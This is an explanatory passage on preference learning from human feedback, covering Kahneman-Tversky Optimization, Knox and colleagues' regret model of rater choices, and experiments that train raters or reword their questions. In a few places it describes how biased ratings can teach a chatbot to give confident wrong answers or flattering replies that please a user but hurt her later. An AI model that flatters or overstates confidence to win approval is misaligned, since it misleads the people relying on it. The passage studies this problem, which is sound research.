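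In tests by Ethayarajh and colleagues on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, the method matched or beat direct preference optimisation, a popular method that learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. The tests measured mathematical reasoning as well as the opinions of people and GPT-4, so the result doesn't depend only on judges who might share the raters' biases. The method also worked with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. Researchers still use it, for instance in *MR-Align* (2025), which is meant to make reasoning models more factual.

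Kahneman-Tversky Optimization does not correct a rater's mistakes. For example, a rater might approve any answer whose impression on her scores above 1.2. She would approve a confident wrong answer that scores 1.5 and reject a hesitant correct one that scores 1. Training on her labels would then make the wrong answer more likely and the correct one less likely. If a fact-checker supplied the labels instead, the same formula would favour the correct answer, but only because the labels had changed.

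The training method deliberately reproduces loss aversion, a human bias, because it aims to maximise the value people themselves place on outcomes. The economists who proposed purifying a patient's answers wanted to remove loss aversion instead, and the method's success doesn't show which approach is right.

The method can use thumbs ratings, which companies can collect cheaply from millions of users, but this convenience also carries a risk. Any method that assumes users' approval means a response is good could have the same problem as the withdrawn update. OpenAI has not named the training objective it used for that update, so there is no reason to blame this method for it.

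### Interpreting choices as judgements of regret

Sometimes the raters judge well, but the algorithm is based on a wrong assumption about how they judge. When raters compare clips of a robot or a game character, the usual method assumes that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people also care about whether the robot or character made good decisions.

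Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for every step and starts five steps from its destination. In one clip it takes two steps towards the destination, and in the other two steps away. Both clips total −2 points, so the usual method predicts that raters will be indifferent, although nearly everyone would prefer the first.

Knox and colleagues instead use regret, which here means the reward lost through poor decisions, not an emotion. When each action has a predictable result, it is

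regret = best total available at the start − (reward in the clip + best total available at the end)

At the start, the best total the robot can get is −5. After two steps in the right direction, the best it can get from there is −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two steps in the wrong direction, the best it can get from there is −7, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) has an example in which both clips also total −2 and the worse one also has a regret of 4. Putting the difference in regret into the noisily rational formula gives a 98% chance that a rater will prefer the first clip.

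Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose based on regret, an unlimited number of their choices would reveal a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. This is not always the case if people choose based on total reward. They also collected people's choices in a simple delivery game. Regret predicted these choices better than total reward did, and the reward functions inferred by assuming regret tended to produce better behaviour.

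The method assumes that raters can recognise a good decision, which is less likely when they know little about the subject. It also assumes that they ignore luck: a rater who judges by regret would mark someone down for buying a lottery ticket with poor odds, even if it won. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or its outcome, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

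Regret therefore corrects how the algorithm interprets raters but leaves the raters' own mistakes in place. Someone who believes the confident wrong answer will also believe that giving it was a good decision. For a single answer with nothing after it, using regret doesn't change the result. If the best available answer makes an impression of 2.5, the regrets are 1.5 for the hesitant correct answer and 1 for the confident wrong one. The difference is still 0.5, so the wrong answer still wins 62% of comparisons.

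The choice between reward and regret could matter more for a long conversation or a task with many steps. For example, a flattering reply might please a user at once but lead her to resign from her job a week later. A rater who saw only that reply might approve it, while one who saw the whole sequence and judged the decisions in it could mark it down.

### Changing the raters' training and the question

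Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices fit the algorithm's assumption about how people choose. The researchers knew the true reward function because they had taught participants how the delivery game awards points, so they could check what an algorithm inferred from the participants' choices.

In one experiment, researchers showed about 40 people the total reward for each clip, another group of about 40 the regret, and a third group neither figure. Each figure moved people's choices towards the model based on it. But researchers can only show these figures if they already know the reward function, which an algorithm normally has to discover.

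Training people is more practical. The researchers taught ten people to judge by total reward and ten by regret, and compared them with ten untrained people. Both kinds of training shifted choices as intended. Training in regret also helped an algorithm infer better rewards, while training in total reward made the inferences worse. The researchers then repeated the training with new participants and had them judge a different game. Only those trained in total reward shifted their choices as intended. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired out the people trained in regret.

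The cheapest change was to the question. Groups of nine people each answered one version:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Asking about immediate outcomes produced a small but statistically significant shift towards total reward. Asking about decision-making shifted choices slightly towards regret, but the shift was not statistically significant. In a version of the game with unpredictable tunnels, a question meant to favour a third model of choice instead produced a significant shift towards regret.

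These groups were very small. The statistical tests also appear to treat every choice as a separate observation, even though each trained participant made 50 of them. One person's habits could therefore affect many data points and make the results look more certain than they are.

Teaching raters how to judge can correct a bias or create one, depending on what they learn. If they are taught to judge only immediate outcomes, their answers will fit the most common algorithm better, but they may stop rewarding good decisions that pay off later. Raters may also change their answers for reasons of their own. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and others in which people who thought they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the behaviour they wanted.

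A chatbot developer could ask raters "Which answer is more accurate?" instead of "Which answer do you prefer?" That would discourage them from rewarding a pleasant tone, but it probably isn't enough. Hosking and colleagues asked raters directly about factual errors, and the raters still missed more errors in assertive answers. The researchers suggest using trained raters with a reason to be careful, or combining several people's judgements. Combining judgements removes individual mistakes but not a bias that most raters share, so raters also need the time and sources to check what they read. If checking removed the 1.5 that confidence adds, the hesitant correct answer would win 73% of comparisons, and collecting more comparisons would make the reward model more likely to score the correct answer higher.
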